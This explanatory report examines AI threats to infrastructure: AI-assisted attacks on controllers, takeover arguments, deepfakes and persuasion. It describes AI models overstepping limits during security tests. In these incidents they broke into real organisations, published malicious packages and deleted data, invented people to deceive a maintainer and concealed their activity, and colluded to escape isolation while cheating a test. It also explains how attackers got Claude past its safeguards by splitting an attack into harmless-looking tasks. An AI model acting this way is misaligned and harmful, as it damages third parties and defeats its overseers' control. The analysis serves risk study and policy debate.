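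The tests measured planning, not execution. A plan that looks complete can fail because the plant has changed a password, replaced a controller, or mislabelled equipment in its records. Frenos also sells security testing to the companies such results would alarm. But its researchers used a fairly simple setup to guide the models, and Harry Thomas, a Frenos co-founder, thinks a better one could have raised the scores.

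Jones (2026) reported a similar finding in September in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*. In those tests, Claude could help hackers develop strategies for attacking the kind of programmable logic controllers (PLCs) that water utilities use.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how well models carry out attacks. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), Folkerts and colleagues had models attempt a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial network. The newest models tested, from early 2026, averaged fewer than two steps and never completed more than three. Developers have released much stronger models since then, so these results don't show whether the plans in the Frenos tests would have worked.

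### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-known case of hackers handing most of an operation to AI involved spying, not sabotage. In September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. It concluded with high confidence that the users were a Chinese state-sponsored group, and published its findings that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them.

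The hackers told Claude that it was running legitimate tests for a security company, and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless by themselves. Claude then mapped networks, searched for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it collected. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each intrusion, for example to approve the move from exploring a network to breaking in.

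Claude also made mistakes. It sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery. The hackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outside specialists disagreed about how much the case proved. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would let other organisations look for the same intruders and check Anthropic's account. Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Critics also pointed out that the hackers relied largely on freely available tools, and that Anthropic benefits when people think its models are powerful.

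The 80 to 90 per cent figure also depends on what counts as work. If AI runs 1,000 routine scans in an operation and people make five difficult decisions, AI has performed more than 99 per cent of the actions, but the operation would fail without the people. The figure is more useful as evidence of how much labour the hackers saved. One operator who only has to approve the important steps can supervise several intrusions at once.

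A spy can copy a chemical company's files without knowing how its reactors work, so the campaign does not show that AI could have damaged a reactor. But a saboteur also has to find targets and get into their networks, and Claude did much of that work.

Anthropic banned the accounts it identified. This kind of safeguard works only while attackers use a model that a company hosts.

### Does AI change only the scale of attacks?

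The experts Sabin interviewed in August said AI was not fundamentally changing how hackers break into these systems. Diana Kelley of Noma Security said AI reduces the time, cost and expertise needed to exploit "weaknesses that already exist". The public cases support her. The Siemens scripts exploit known flaws and default passwords, and the hackers in Monterrey guessed at passwords. None of the incidents with published details involved a new way of damaging equipment.

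But attacks on a large enough scale can have effects that no single attack could. A grid's spare capacity normally covers the loss of one large component, but not the loss of hundreds of small ones at once. In August 2019, Britain lost about 1,900 megawatts of generation within a few minutes after a lightning strike. The grid operator was holding only about 1,000 megawatts in reserve, and more than a million customers lost power.

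Hackers would need to stop 380 generators of 5 megawatts each, at almost the same time, to match that loss. If a specialist team took a month to prepare each attack, it would need more than 30 years, and owners would fix many of the weaknesses before it finished. If AI cut the preparation to a day per site, the team could be ready in about a year, or sooner if many of the sites shared the same controllers and contractor. These numbers are only illustrative, since the sites would differ and somebody would probably notice. But each attack in this example is of a known kind, and together they could cause a blackout that the July attack on one generator could not.

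AI may also change who can attack. In RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says the centre managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its wider supporting organisations in the year to May 2026, and believed about three quarters were linked to states. States already have specialists, so AI mostly saves them time. It could make a bigger difference to criminals and small political groups, who have had fewer such skills. These groups are also harder to deter, because if they stay anonymous they may not have to expect retaliation as a government would.

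AI also helps attackers adapt quickly to defensive measures, according to the NSA and its partners. It helps them work slowly, too, when that is safer. Paul Shaver of the security firm Armadin told Sabin that AI agents can already explore networks and analyse large amounts of data without necessarily setting off alerts. Thomas added that, unlike a human hacker, AI does not run out of patience.

So "scale and not kind" describes the individual attacks well but is a poor guide to the total danger. It would also become less accurate if AI could run an attack without people. Models have already entered real companies' systems by mistake during tests.

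### Small damage and falling barriers

The attacks of 2026 did little lasting harm. They caused pressure losses, flooding, boil-water notices and a four-day shutdown that had no noticeable effect on the British grid. John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo argues that successful attacks on small or rural utilities do not pose a broad threat to the public, because countries such as the United States and Britain have many separate utilities that use different equipment. He still thinks governments should treat the attacks as warnings.

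How reassuring this is depends on why the damage was small. If the attackers were trying to cause a disaster and failed, the physical protections and backup procedures are working. If they wanted to embarrass the United States, as David Brumley of the security company Bugcrowd thinks many such attackers do at first, the small damage is weak evidence of what they could have done. The attackers in Ukraine were inside the power companies' networks for months, doing no visible damage, before they switched anything off.

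Figures on software flaws also need careful reading. The French technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent.

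Most newly discovered flaws never lead to an attack. Many are in software that few people use, or are too awkward to exploit. But if the share that attackers exploit has held steady at 1.4 per cent, the number they exploit has more than doubled, from fewer than 700 in 2025 to 1,400 out of 100,000. The 2026 figure may also rise, because attackers sometimes exploit a flaw long after somebody reports it.

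The count also leaves out the weakness that mattered most in July, which was controllers left open to the internet. VulnCheck would not normally count this as a software flaw, because the mistake is in how the utility set up its equipment. Such mistakes are hard to eliminate. According to the advisory on Siemens controllers, owners may not know their equipment is exposed, because an outside contractor set up the remote access. Jim Richberg of the security company Fortinet says that small utilities make up 81 per cent of US public water systems, and that many of them lack the expertise to fix the problem themselves. Under the Biden administration, the EPA tried to require basic cybersecurity from water utilities, but withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court.

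The evidence from 2026 fairly strongly supports the conclusion that more small attacks are likely, whether or not the targeted utilities use AI themselves. Exposed controllers are common, the skill needed to attack them is falling, and attackers have already caused minor disruption at dozens of utilities. The evidence supports only a weak conclusion about large attacks. To cause a long regional blackout or mass poisoning, attackers would need to understand many different sites and defeat their physical protections, and no public case shows AI helping anyone to do that.

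## Whether AI could break into systems on its own

In the attacks on infrastructure described so far, people chose the target and AI did part of the work. A ban on giving AI access to infrastructure would not stop an AI system that chose its own targets and broke in, because a ban restrains only those who obey it. Some writers on AI risk have argued for more than a decade that a sufficiently capable system with its own aims would break in without human help.

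### The takeover argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagines an AI far more intelligent than any person, with what he calls "cognitive superpowers". It can improve its own design, hack software around the world, manipulate people, earn vast sums, plan better than its opponents and invent new weapons. Keeping such a system off a power grid's network would do little to protect the grid, because the AI could hack the network, pay somebody to connect it, or persuade an engineer to connect it.

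This argument won't persuade anyone who doubts that such an intelligence is possible. Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, therefore supposes that AI is only about as able as a skilled person working remotely. The danger then comes from the number of copies that could run at once, because training a model takes far more computing than running it. If training takes 10^30 calculations and one copy needs 10^14 a second, or about 3 × 10^21 a year, the computing used for training could run about 300 million copies for a year.

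Karnofsky, drawing on a forecasting report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, estimates the number of AI copies at several hundred million. That is equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and recruit people to own property for them.

The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt tried to make such stories concrete in *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives* (2023), four vignettes about an imagined future model. In one, training has given the model a strong drive to acquire information, and it breaks into computers to get more. Others start from human misuse or economic competition. Steinhardt found some of the stories, including the one about hacking, harder to make work than he had expected, and he moderately lowered his estimate of the danger.

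The full argument needs six premises:

1. Developers build AI that can plan, do research and hack at least as well as skilled people. (Capability)
2. Some of these systems pursue aims that nobody intended. (Motive)
3. Those aims give them a reason to acquire money, computers or weapons, and to resist shutdown. (Motive)
4. They can get into systems that nobody connected them to, by hacking, by paying people or by persuading them. (Capability)
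5. The systems side with each other, instead of some of them helping people to stop the rest. (Mostly motive)
6. They can keep what they have gained when people try to take it back. (Capability)

Karnofsky's argument is almost entirely about capability. He asks the reader to assume that, for "some weird reason", people keep designing AI systems that work together to overthrow them, and he leaves the question of why to later essays. His essay can therefore persuade someone that a hostile population of AIs would be dangerous without showing that one is likely to exist.

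An access ban fails as soon as AI can get into systems that nobody connected it to, which happens well before the end of this list. An AI could break in without seeking power. A person might order it to, or it might treat the break-in as a shortcut to finishing an ordinary task.

### Break-ins during tests

Until recently, the evidence for such break-ins was mostly hypothetical. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models entered real organisations' systems. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve hidden information. Irregular, an outside testing company, built the exercises.

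Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines online. It was also not told which systems were off limits, and the models ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's public products.

Claude Mythos 5 caused the incident that worries Anthropic most. It published a malicious package in the public repository from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that check new packages for malware. One of these systems leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. Early on, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be unacceptable if the internet it could see was real. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, and continued.

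Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise, and it downloaded user data and deleted records. An unreleased research model, unable to reach its intended target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised the company was real, but it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points. In the fourth incident, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

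None of this required much skill. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its first account of the incidents, mentions weak passwords and pages that required no password. The two victims Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything.

In that July account, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure to make the model behave as its developers intend. By September it had changed its mind and also blamed the models' biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when this could do harm.

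Experiments on Mythos 5 had changed the company's view. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model the outputs it had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies classified 79 per cent of them as signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly identified only 1 per cent as such during the incident. The researchers also reran the incident from just before the model committed to publishing the package, adding evidence that the internet was real. In 88 per cent of reruns, up from about 11 per cent, the model acknowledged that its target might be real, but it still acted outside the exercise about 45 per cent of the time, the same rate as before. Telling the model outright that the host was on the public internet did stop it from publishing the package by its original route.

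So the false belief that it was in a simulation explains only part of what Mythos 5 did. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task in any of the four incidents, no coordination between copies and no attempt to hide evidence. It believes none of the incidents would have happened if the test machines had been offline, as everyone intended. Anthropic is judging its own products, but it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

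Meta and Google had similar incidents. Meta confirmed its case on 5 August (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). It said Irregular had accidentally let the model access the internet (quoted in Willison, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026). Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and would publish a full retrospective.

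Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that this also happened during an exercise by Irregular, in which the fictional company had the same name as a real one. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found exposed credentials in the other two. It stopped once it identified the companies as real.

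Google said the incidents did no damage and it did not consider them misalignment, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). That may be right, since Gemini stopped each time. But Anthropic initially reached a similar conclusion and later regretted relying so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

The eight cases from these three developers are weaker evidence than eight independent ones, because the same testing company built the exercises and similar mistakes put the models online. Still, they suggest that the behaviour is not limited to one developer's models.

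### The British and OpenAI cases

In a separate case, testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave models internet access so that the models could download tools, and switched off the developers' hacking filters. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models in late July 2026. In ten of those runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, for a total of 19 actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them in a single run. Mythos 5 took the other 17, which implies that it acted without authorisation in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth.

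In the most serious incident, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code and, when challenged, tried to make its earlier activity look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents used what it had left for them.

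Anthropic had not found concealment or cooperation in its own four incidents. AISI has identified no real-world harm and cannot be certain when the agent understood it was acting in the real world. A faulty prompt had led some agents to believe their task had no permitted solution, which may have pushed them towards forbidden ones. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

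Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off the power of the developers' new tools. A stunt seems unlikely for a government body that sells no models and had to admit that its own controls were weak.

Another difference in OpenAI's case, also from July, is that its models got online by defeating controls. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that should have worked separately cooperated, got past the measures isolating them from the internet, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems. They also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were trying to cheat on a hacking test. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

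### What the break-ins show

AI models can get into systems that nobody meant them to access. In the takeover argument, they do this because they have acquired some large aim of their own, but in 2026 AI did this just to finish a test.

The cases show less about infrastructure, because the models entered websites, databases and software services. None reached a weapon, and nobody has reported that one reached an industrial controller. But guessed passwords and exposed credentials would also work against many small utilities, and a model that scans thousands of targets for a way to finish its task could plausibly hit a water system by accident. In an August letter about the Meta incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) warned that, without federal testing standards, a future model could "compromise critical infrastructure, financial systems, or sensitive data".

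Every one of these models had been instructed to hack something. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where instructions differ and safeguards are on, but its follow-up tests only partly support this. In simulated coding tasks unrelated to hacking, Mythos 5 tried to get out of its restricted environment in 59 per cent of runs, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, never did. In a simulated version of the capture-the-flag incident, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent. Anthropic designed these tests to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates in normal use should be much lower. The improvement suggests that developers can train much of the recklessness out of a model, but they have not yet removed all of it.

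Nobody can estimate a probability from these incidents. Anthropic found seven harmful runs in more than 141,000, while AISI found ten in 122. The difference probably reflects how many runs combined an open connection with a very hard task more than how dangerous the models were.

No developer or tester has reported a model planning to seize power. Cotra, whose forecasts Karnofsky used, is still much more pessimistic than most. She was one of the independent investigators of the OpenAI case, and she writes that, compared with the cheating known from six months earlier, the behaviour felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She is giving her intuition about how serious the behaviour was, not estimating that takeover is more likely than not. Her view deserves some weight because she studied the records closely, but going the rest of the way could be much harder than getting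 this far.

In the scenario Cotra fears, AI systems would first gain control of the company that builds them, not of weapons. Governments and armed forces would later come to depend on later versions of those systems. Karnofsky also expects people to put AI in charge of many robots and weapons because it is profitable. In both accounts, humans hand over much of the access themselves. A ban on such access would close this easy route, so someone who accepts the takeover argument still has a reason to support one, though they can't expect it to be enough.

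### Air gaps

An AI can't hack equipment that no signal can reach. This objection to the hacking risk is strongest for nuclear launch. American missile crews have to turn their keys by hand, so an intruder on a computer network would lack most of what a launch requires. An AI would more plausibly cause a nuclear war by making leaders believe that an attack had begun.

Air gaps protect less than they seem to, because staff still have to carry updates and files across them, which is how Stuxnet reached Iran's centrifuges. A bigger problem is that many systems have no air gap, including the water systems that hackers attacked in July.

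People can also be wrong about whether a system is isolated. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that their test machines were online until July, six months after the earliest incident. OpenAI's test machines had no direct connection to the internet, but they could reach an internal service that did. A small water utility whose contractor set up its remote access is at least as likely to be mistaken as these specialist organisations, which were testing models for dangerous hacking skills.

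A real air gap still has an advantage over an access ban, which relies on people to follow it. The gap also stops intruders who don't know or care about the ban.

### Electricity, spare parts and human hands

AI runs on computers that need power, cooling, replacement parts and people to install them. An AI that blacked out a country might cut off its own power. The factories that make advanced chips depend on suppliers in many countries, and robots could not take over all of that work today. An AI that planned far ahead would therefore have good reason to keep the world's infrastructure running.

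Karnofsky replies that an AI would not need to attack early. It could behave well while people built more data centres and robots, earning money and finding human allies to rent servers in their own names. Even a fairly small site that was safe from shutdown could house a very large number of copies. This reply is coherent, but it weakens his argument. If a takeover takes years and relies on many people, they have more chances to notice it, and one of the helpers is more likely to change sides.

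An AI's physical dependence also restrains it only if it thinks about its own future. The models in the 2026 tests were reckless rather than far-sighted. An agent pursuing a narrow task might cut power to a region without considering whether its own data centre was on the same grid.

### Getting caught

Defenders caught some of the break-ins quickly. The Python repository removed Mythos 5's package within an hour, and AISI stopped its tests within about an hour of finding the problem. The model acted conspicuously in both cases.

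Quieter activity lasted much longer. Anthropic did not find the January incident until August, after its first search missed it. At OpenAI, a team had seen agents getting online without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how far the problem went. A security alert on 19 July led staff to the break-in at Hugging Face. Both companies have since tightened their monitoring. Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents, although another new monitor, which reviews records afterwards, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 case.

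Karnofsky expects warning signs but doubts that they would be enough. He compares a takeover to a revolution, in which people who have stayed quiet for years start fighting once they see a chance of winning. The events of summer 2026 are mixed evidence for this comparison. There were clear warnings, and developers responded by changing their tests, training and security, but those changes were aimed at the failures people had noticed.

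Defenders would also have AI. Many governments and companies run capable models, which could search for intruders as persistently as the intruders searched for weaknesses. Karnofsky argues that this balance of power would not help if the AIs sided with each other against people, and much of the disagreement about takeover is about whether they would. Agents in the AISI and OpenAI tests did cooperate without permission, but they did it to get through tests. That is far from showing that defensive systems around the world would abandon the people they protect.

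### The difficulty of killing everyone

Even an AI that took over many systems might be unable to cause human extinction. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer and colleagues at RAND examined whether AI could do so through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or malicious geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to do harm). The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) summarises their conclusion that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity by itself, but could do great damage if people gave it that goal, access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

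In the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer lists four things an AI would need to cause extinction. He argues that the attempt would fail if any one were missing.

| What the AI would need, according to RAND | Capability or motive | Closest evidence from the 2026 tests |
|---|---|---|
| The objective of causing extinction | Motive | None. The models were pursuing the tasks that testers had set. |
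| Control of key physical systems | Capability | None reported. The models entered databases, servers and software services. |
| The ability to keep running without human maintainers | Capability | None. |
| The ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection | Capability | Partial. An agent in AISI's tests invented people to deceive a software maintainer, who refused its code. |

If all four are necessary, preventing any one of them prevents extinction. An access ban targets the control of physical systems, so on RAND's account a ban that really kept AI away from those systems would be enough. But the four are connected, because an AI that could deceive people for long enough could probably get someone to give it physical control despite the ban.

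The Existential Risk Observatory, which works to reduce such dangers, thinks RAND underestimates the risk. It argues that an AI that had already taken control could turn people against one another and would have no reason to hurry. This is a fair criticism of any analysis that looks for a single decisive attack. But the Observatory assumes humans have already lost control, and RAND's requirements for deception and physical control are largely about whether an AI could get that far.

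Most decisions about infrastructure also have to account for harms far smaller than extinction. An AI that met none of RAND's four requirements could still contribute to a nuclear war that billions of people survived. A reckless agent could disable dozens of water systems even if it had no aim of hurting people and couldn't survive without them.

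## How AI can be used to deceive the people in charge

An attacker who can't break into a control room may be able to fool someone who works there. That person already has the codes, passwords or authority, so an access ban doesn't prevent this kind of attack. The danger depends on the target. A leader in a crisis can order an attack, and an engineer can give away a password or open a valve. Members of the public can't do any of these things, but their anger can push a leader to escalate.

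### A fake video in a crisis

In her Foreign Affairs essay *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025), Erin Dumbacher of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes how deepfakes might reach a president. Deepfakes are images, videos or recordings convincingly altered or generated with AI. When American warning systems report a threat, officials try to confirm it by checking satellite data, foreign leaders' recent statements, and accounts from the ground on social media and in foreign news. Officers, civil servants and political appointees then decide what to pass on to their superiors. A deepfake could mislead them at any of these steps. It could also reach Donald Trump directly, because he sees deepfakes on his own phone and sometimes reposts them.

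Dumbacher thinks a deepfake might lead an American leader to mistake a Russian missile test for the start of an attack. Suppose that during such a test, a video appears of a Russian general who seems to announce a strike. The president believes it and puts American bombers on alert. Russia notices the bombers and raises its own alert. Analysts who check their satellite images again will now see real Russian preparations for war, so proving that the video was fake may no longer calm anybody.

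People could break this chain at several points. An analyst can check whether any sensor or intercepted message supports the video, an official can phone Moscow, and the president can wait, which US policy allows. But these checks work best before the first real alert. Dumbacher suggests making some of them compulsory, such as requiring a president to confer with congressional leaders before a nuclear first strike, or giving intelligence staff a set period to validate the information.

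She would also keep AI out of early warning and nuclear command, apart from simple tasks such as switching on backup power. This access ban would prevent an AI from reporting a nonexistent attack when it interprets radar data, but it wouldn't prevent a president from being deceived by a video on their phone.

Leaders of nuclear states have passed on fakes. Singer writes that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and shared them online, though he gives no examples. In May 2025, days after a ceasefire with India, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Senate that a British newspaper had praised his country's air force. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn established that the front page he relied on was fake. That September, Trump posted and later deleted an AI-generated video in which he appears to promise Americans "medbeds", nonexistent machines said to cure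 any disease. Neither episode led to a military order.

Cruder fakes have come closer to causing harm. During the Mumbai terrorist attacks of November 2008, a caller posing as India's foreign minister threatened Pakistan's president, and Pakistan reportedly put its air force on high alert. The same caller reportedly failed to reach the US secretary of state because her staff's checks were stricter. In 2016 Pakistan's defence minister responded to an invented story about an Israeli nuclear threat by reminding Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry replied that the story was fictitious, and the matter ended there.

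Leaders could be deceived this way before AI, which mainly makes good fakes easier to produce. The caller in 2008 had to be a competent mimic. By 2023, according to *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (Byman, Gao and colleagues, 2023), nearly anyone involved in a conflict could generate realistic audio and video of the other side's leaders. In 2025, according to a Lowy Institute article, someone imitated the voice of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio to try to get information from his counterparts.

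### What a launch code proves

Sceptics argue convincingly that a deepfaked president could not trigger a nuclear launch, the most frightening scenario. American crews compare codes and do not act on a familiar voice, so even a perfect imitation would fail. Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic?*, similarly looks more to institutions than to digital detection tools for protection against deepfakes.

People also discount media they have reason to doubt. A few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a widely shared deepfake showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their weapons. Zelensky responded the same day, and Ukrainian forces kept fighting.

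Authentication codes show who sent an order, but a president who has been deceived can still send one with genuine codes. The same limit applies to messages between governments. In October 2022 Russia's defence minister telephoned several of his NATO counterparts and told them that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. Nobody doubted who was calling, but the claim was false. The United States, Britain and France publicly rejected it, and international inspectors found no sign of such a bomb. In an analysis described by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), Polina Sinovets says the campaign also used deepfakes and argues that it risked a war between Russia and NATO.

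A deception can also do damage without persuading anyone to launch a weapon. It may be enough to delay a message, make leaders distrust a true one, or make them misread the other side. Scepticism protects people from false threats, but it also makes them harder to reassure. Suppose a leader who wants to end a crisis records a sincere offer to withdraw his forces. If his opponents have already seen five fake videos of him that week, they may assume this one is fake too and ignore it.

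A few fake videos, none of them convincing on its own, might together persuade leaders that they are in a severe crisis, which would make them more likely to believe the next false alarm.

Authentication therefore protects against forged orders, as the sceptics say, but it does much less to protect a leader's judgment. Nobody knows how often leaders would be deceived. No deepfake is publicly known to have changed the alert level of a nuclear force, and the closest precedents involved a phone call and a false news story.

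### The Binance theft

Attackers deceive staff far more often, and the results are much better documented. On 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the largest theft of its kind on record. The FBI blamed a North Korean group it calls TraderTraitor (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denies the accusation.

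Binance investigated the attack and traced it back to June, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). An engineer on the exchange's wallet team downloaded a developer tool that hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his passwords, but by then the hackers knew what his job was and who his colleagues were.

In September they contacted one of those colleagues, who was looking for a new job, and pretended to represent an invented company. They interviewed him several times and then had him download a coding test with malware hidden in it. On 20 October the hackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two more developers. Nine days later they ran a script against the service that approves transfers and emptied five wallets of a single currency within four minutes.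 By 3 November Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion.

People disagree about how much AI mattered in the Binance theft. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) quotes the company's founder, Changpeng Zhao, who said after the theft that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now". Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, disagrees in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He lists the fake recruiter, the malicious file and the reused passwords, and says "none of it required a model". He thinks the only new element was that the hackers used Binance's own AI against it.

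Segal's company sells a system for spotting suspicious activity in video calls. He would gain if people thought AI-generated interviewers had caused the theft, which makes his denial more credible. But even if a step did not require AI, the hackers may still have used it. The fake employer won the engineer's trust partly with a social media account full of personal photos and videos, which Binance called more advanced than earlier deceptions of this type. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, says it is unclear whether AI made the photos and videos. Accounts also differ on whether the engineer met the supposed chief executive by video or only exchanged text with him.

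Simple precautions might have stopped the hackers. Segal recommends running unfamiliar code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user deletes afterwards. This works even if nobody spots the lie. He also points out that an employee who becomes suspicious after a fake interview has a reason not to report it, because they would have to admit to job hunting on a company laptop. Employers can promise in advance not to punish employees for this. Tighter limits on what the internal AI tool could access might also have blocked one step of the attack, although hackers who already controlled an engineer's computer might have found another way.

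Power and water companies also employ engineers who have valuable passwords and look for new jobs, so hackers could try the same trick on these engineers. The last step would be harder than at Binance, because the hackers would still have to understand the equipment and get past its interlocks.

### Phishing emails and cloned voices

The first Ukrainian blackout began with infected email attachments, and AI can now research the recipients of such emails and write to each one individually. Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). They sent phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a link or revealing a password, to 101 participants in four groups. Among recipients of generic emails, 12 per cent clicked. The rate was 54 per cent for emails by human experts,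 54 per cent for emails that AI researched and wrote by itself, and 56 per cent for AI emails that a person had improved.

Each group had only about 25 people, too few to distinguish between the last three results. Clicking a link also doesn't mean someone would give up a password. But the AI, using models that are now two years old, matched experts who had spent time on each recipient.

People also have trouble telling cloned voices from real ones. *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker's about 80 per cent of the time. They correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

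Deepfakes have already been used to deceive employees. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, an engineering company, transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of his colleagues. A few months later, a Ferrari executive became suspicious of a caller who sounded like the chief executive. He asked which book the chief executive had recently recommended to him, and the caller hung up. If a power company operator gets a call from someone who sounds like her supervisor asking her to open a breaker, she could ask a similar question or call the supervisor back on a known number.

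An attacker who can choose among many targets is more likely to succeed. If 200 employees each have a 2 per cent chance of falling for a message, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one does is about 98 per cent. If the harmful act needs two particular people, and each checks the request separately, the probability of fooling both is 1 in 2,500. The second person adds little protection if he trusts the first instead of checking.

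### Persuading the public

To pressure a leader, an attacker has to spread a claim, get enough people to believe it, and hope that they demand action and that the leader gives in. News organisations and governments can rebut the claim, and the leader can refuse to be hurried. Research on AI persuasion deals almost entirely with the step where people change their minds.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiments on AI persuasion, described in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Nearly 77,000 British adults took part, and most discussed one of 707 political issues with an AI model that was trying to persuade them. A typical conversation lasted nine minutes. The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale compared with a control group. In a follow-up with another version of GPT-4o,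 36 to 42 per cent of the initial effect remained a month later.

The models persuaded people mostly with facts, or statements that looked like facts. Models told to supply information were 27 per cent more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual never added more than 1 point. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A small open-weight model matched an older version of GPT-4o when it drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and a second model chose the most persuasive one. This raised its effect from about 6 points to 9.

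*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which about six minutes of talking to a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, even though people with firm loyalties seem harder to move.

All of these participants had agreed to have the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. In the study, 3,160 American voters first had four weeks to get used to an AI assistant. For the next eight weeks, some voters' assistants quietly argued against the voter's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever the subject fitted. Others used an unmodified assistant and had one openly persuasive conversation at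 the end.

The single open conversation moved opinions about ten times as much as the eight weeks of hidden persuasion. In a hypothetical ballot, the conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the hidden persuasion by 1 point, too little to distinguish from zero. Four in ten participants in the hidden-persuasion group never saw the assistant mention basic income, even after the researchers added features to encourage the topic. Those who did see its arguments still changed their opinions much less than people who had the open conversation. The hidden-persuasion group also rated the assistant as more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

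This is reassuring about a company that secretly slants its chatbot, but less reassuring about a crisis, when people look for news and encounter the subject all day. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a doctored video appeared to show a Pakistani general admitting the loss of two jets, and some Indian news outlets repeated it. None of the experiments measured how people respond to such false reports, or whether their response would sway a leader.

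### From a survey answer to an act

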